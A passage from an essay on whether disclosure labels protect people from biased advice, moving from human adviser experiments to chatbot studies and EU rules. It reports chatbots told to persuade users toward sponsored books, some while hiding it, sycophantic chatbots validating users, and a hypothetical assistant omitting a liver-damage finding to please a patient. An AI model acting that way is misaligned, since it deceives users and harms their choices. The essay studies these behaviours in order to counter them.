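Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who knew that estimators would read about their conflict of interest raised their suggestions by a further $4. The average gap between advice and estimate grew by only about $2.50, and the estimators' errors increased significantly.

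The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average estimate in the disclosed condition was almost exactly right because people generally undervalued the coins and the inflated advice happened to cancel this out. But individual estimates were further from the truth, which matters more to anyone who has to act on one.

Cain describes a second experiment, with 261 people, that used a more familiar task. Estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh after reading about their size, age and location. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out any disclosure by hand. Advisers who profited from high estimates suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates without disclosure, and about $52,000 above with it.

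When warned about the conflict, the estimators subtracted an average of about $25,600 from the advice, compared with $11,200 without the warning. That wasn't enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned $0.87 per house instead of $1.37.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. An adviser who expects the listener to discount his advice may give a higher number to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called *moral licensing*. Their later article, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examines both mechanisms.

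Neither has to apply to a chatbot. A company can put a banner above the conversation without changing the model, so the answers stay the same and any extra discounting is a gain. But the strategic problem could return through training. If developers trained a model on ratings from users who had read a warning and therefore discounted measured praise, the model might learn to praise users more.

Robertson (2011), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' half of the coin experiment online, using advice based on the averages from the original. Participants' estimates were off by an average of $3.56 with honest advice, $4.85 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one, measured against well-informed advisers' private estimates. This confirms that people don't discount enough to make up for worse advice, but it doesn't show that the disclosure itself harmed them, because participants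 who read it also received more inflated numbers.

Robertson thinks disclosure failed partly because people had nothing better to rely on. Without an adviser, participants misjudged the value of a jar of coins by an average of $11.65. He expects disclosure to help more where advisers know little more than their clients, as may be true of stockbrokers picking shares. The migraine patient is more like the participants, because if she rejects everything the assistant tells her about the tablet, she can only guess at its effect on the liver.

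A warning can fail even when it gives the direction of the bias. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing suggested answers that were 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestions came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Others read that this person "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another, or that the number was random. The suggestions had a large effect, and none of the warnings significantly changed it.

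Only about 28 students received each warning, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't test telling students the rule behind the suggestions. For example, the high suggestion for the US population was 422 million. A student who knew that this was 50 per cent too high could have divided by 1.5 to get the correct answer, 281 million, while one who knew only that it was too high had to guess how far to come down.

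### When disclosure doesn't backfire

Later experiments have not always found that advisers behave worse after disclosing their interests. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers didn't expect their clients to react strongly to disclosure, which removed the strategic reason to exaggerate. They also didn't consider deception more acceptable after disclosure.

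Competition may also restrain advisers. Deck and Tracy studied a market in which advisers had reputations to protect in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. They warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and suggest it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But reputation restrains advisers only if clients eventually learn that the advice was bad, and they may never learn this when an adviser leaves out a finding.

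Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, offer another explanation for the disagreement. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, an adviser may be biased without knowing it, and the patient can't be sure the adviser is biased. A chatbot user faces similar uncertainty, because a sycophantic model can give many honest answers.

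### Labels that name an AI as the author

Authorship labels seem to do little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Although 92 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly change how far views moved.

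Both labels described the author as an expert, and neither explained why the author chose these arguments over others. A reader who assumes that experts explain things fairly would have had no reason to change her mind about the message. She could also judge the arguments about student athletes for herself, since their quality doesn't depend on who wrote them.

Who wrote a message might matter more when readers consider what it leaves out, since they can't judge an argument they never see. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much messages changed people's views, but not what people thought about the arguments the messages left out.

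In a preliminary study, Bródy, Rouillard and Asherov found that people treat AI-written text much like human language. They conclude that disclosing the source isn't enough to manage the risks of synthetic text.

### Advertising labels in a conversation

Advertising labels disclose a commercial interest. They may help people notice that a chatbot is promoting something, but the best trial so far found no clear evidence that the labels change what people choose.

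Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

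| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

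The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. If the reported standard errors are right, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The warning and labels may have helped a little, but they fell far short of undoing the persuasion.

The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they should have been as good as the others. But many participants would presumably have chosen a different book if the chatbot had treated all the books alike. Participants could see from the labels which books the chatbot was promoting, but not whether it had passed over a better one to do so.

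Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it. Salvi and colleagues then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including the one that had seen the labels. If the labels had already told people all they needed to know, the explanation should have had less effect on the group that saw them.

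*LLMAdBench* (2026) compares positions for advertisements in chatbot answers under two disclosure conditions, and notes that disclosure has had relatively little systematic study. It measures people's preferences, which don't show what people infer from an ad.

### Warnings about sycophancy

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation:

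- **AI only:** The banner said that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- **Sycophancy:** It added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Sycophancy and harm:** It also said that this had been shown to damage people's relationships and well-being.

The AI-only banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table gives the effects of the other two banners in standard deviations, compared with no label. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals for the effects on how people judged their own conduct.

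| Outcome | Sycophancy | Sycophancy and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that the user was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not its influence on them. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the effects on how objective the chatbot seemed and on people's belief that they were right are almost the same size, though only the first was statistically significant.

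The researchers had also decided in advance that a label would count as having no meaningful benefit only if the results ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Neither sycophancy warning met that standard for people's belief that they were right, and only the longer one met it for willingness to make amends. These warnings seem to have done little, and possibly nothing, to change people's judgments of themselves.

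Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that someone might distrust a chatbot and still accept its verdict because flattery works through feelings. The warnings didn't significantly reduce how understood and cared for people felt, and earlier research on human flattery found that it can influence people who recognise it as insincere. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them.

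Another possible explanation is the warning's wording. "May agree with you" left people to guess how often the chatbot would agree. The chatbot had instructions to take the user's side whatever had happened, so its approval was no evidence that the user had behaved well. A banner could have said so: "We told this chatbot to say that you were right, whatever you did." Participants learned about the instruction only after the experiment. Repeating the experiment with that banner would show whether people ignore warnings because they can't work out how much to discount the chatbot's approval or because knowing this doesn't help.

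### The cost of doubting an honest assistant

All of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how a warning would affect trust in an honest one. Research on human advisers suggests that a warning would lead some people to reject good advice.

Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, gave 374 people a choice between two lotteries. One had prizes worth $17 on average, and the other had prizes worth $13 and less flexibility in how to spend them. An adviser recommended the better lottery. Some participants also read that the adviser would earn a $10 bonus if they chose that lottery.

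After this disclosure, the share of participants who chose the better lottery fell from 93 to 85 per cent, and the share who wanted a different adviser rose from 14 to 33 per cent. This happened even when participants could see every prize and check the advice for themselves. Sah and Feiler think people took the bonus as a sign of bad character, and found the effect shrank when participants heard that the bonus came from circumstances outside the adviser's control.

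Disclosing an adviser's bonus can also make him look better. If he recommends the better lottery although he would earn more from the worse one, the disclosure shows that he gave up money to do so. An AI assistant might gain trust in the same way if it disclosed its sponsor and told a patient about a cheaper rival to the sponsor's tablet.

People may even take disclosure itself as evidence of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted conflicted advice more when the adviser added that the law required him to disclose the conflict. In a supplementary experiment by Sah and Feiler, however, trust fell by a similar amount whether the disclosure seemed voluntary or mandatory. The first study measured how much people discounted the advice, while the second measured trust in the adviser, which can fall without people giving his advice less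 weight.

The treatment example shows how much users could lose from a vague warning. Suppose 100 users each ask about a different treatment, half the treatments are harmful, and each user takes hers only if she is at least 80 per cent sure it is safe.

| Source | Users who assume they are being taught (0.90) | Users whom a vague warning moves to q = 0.5 (0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50 take a safe treatment, about 6 a harmful one | Nobody takes a treatment |
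| Says "benefit" regardless | 50 take a safe treatment, 50 a harmful one | Nobody takes a treatment |

The same warning prevents 50 people from taking a harmful treatment if the source always says "benefit", but only about six if the source is a teacher. In both cases, 50 people miss out on a treatment that would have helped them. A label stating each source's actual rule would let users trust the teacher and ignore the source that always says "benefit".

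### What EU law requires

European law already requires some disclosure, but its two most relevant rules don't oblige a chatbot to reveal what it left out.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since 17 February 2024. It covers recommender systems, which suggest or rank content for users. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters its recommender system uses and any options users have to change them. The platform must also name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance.

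This is an imprecise form of selection-rule disclosure. A reader who sees "We consider your interests and past activity" learns something about the rule, but not enough to work out how likely the system was to leave out bad news. Article 27 also doesn't require a list of what the system didn't show. It may not apply to many chatbots, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public.

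Article 50 of the AI Act mainly concerns authorship. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to design their chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes the Act as requiring labels on AI-generated content. For text, however, the duty to tell readers applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

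Neither article is mainly about the source's interests, although Article 26 of the Digital Services Act separately requires platforms to label advertisements. A company could therefore tell the migraine patient that she is talking to an AI, as Article 50 requires, and its assistant could still leave out the liver finding because she sounded hopeful.

### Changing the answer instead

With a label, readers still have to correct for a selective answer themselves. Developers could instead change the answer, or users could ask for information in a way that makes selection harder.

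One option is to make the assistant **show the strongest contrary evidence**. If the treatment is harmful, the user hears about the harm. If the assistant looks for a serious harm and finds none, she can learn that too, and her remaining doubt depends on how well it searched. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, a study of AI help with moral decisions, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly argue for "calibrated friction, not unconditional agreement".

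But the assistant has to choose the contrary evidence honestly. Suppose it says the tablet's main drawback is a dry mouth. A patient who trusts this will conclude that the tablet doesn't damage the liver, because that would be a much bigger drawback. A token objection could reassure her more than an answer with no objections. The opposite risk is that an assistant gives one poor study as much space as nine good ones.

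A **fixed selection rule** would stop the answer from depending on what the user hopes to hear. For example, the assistant might always list every serious harm first, then the results of the largest trials. The random chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle followed such a rule and helped people most.

A fixed rule can still leave out something important. Picking three findings at random from ten would usually miss the liver damage. Someone with a stake in the outcome could also choose the rule, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does when he designs his investigation. For example, the maker of a tablet that damages the liver of one patient in two hundred could choose a rule that lists only harms affecting more than one in a hundred.

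**Users can change their requests** without waiting for developers. UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* reports that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. The patient could ask what the trials found without mentioning her hopes, which would give a sycophantic assistant less to agree with. This wouldn't help against an assistant that works for the manufacturer, because its bias doesn't depend on her hopes.

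Asking for a table may protect users from sponsored recommendations. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request for one defeated such recommendations in twelve models. The paper builds on tests by Wu and others, in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when an operator gently steered them towards it. A table that puts both prices side by side makes the more expensive flight harder to recommend. But the user has to know what to compare. For example, a table of drugs' prices, dosages and effectiveness won't show a patient that one of them can damage the liver.

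Robertson favours **independent advice**. He notes that some US states require older homeowners to get it before they take out a reverse mortgage, a loan against the value of their home. A second chatbot might not be independent enough, because its developers may have trained it on similar ratings. If the patient tells both chatbots what she hopes, they may omit the same finding.

Finally, developers could train the assistant to be accurate, so that users are right to treat it as a teacher. A label can only change the user's estimate of q, but training could change how often the assistant actually says "benefit" regardless. If it always does, a user who assumes she is being taught is 90 per cent sure when she should be 50 per cent sure. If training reduced this to one time in ten, she should be 83 per cent sure, and her error would shrink from 40 percentage points to seven without her having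 to read a warning.

Developers could test an answer by giving it to readers who know nothing else about the tablet, asking them how likely the tablet is to cause serious harm, and comparing their replies with the full evidence. An answer that omitted the liver finding could pass a check that each sentence is true, but it would score badly on this test even if every reader liked it. Companies might have to accept some loss of approval, as the ratings of Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot suggest.
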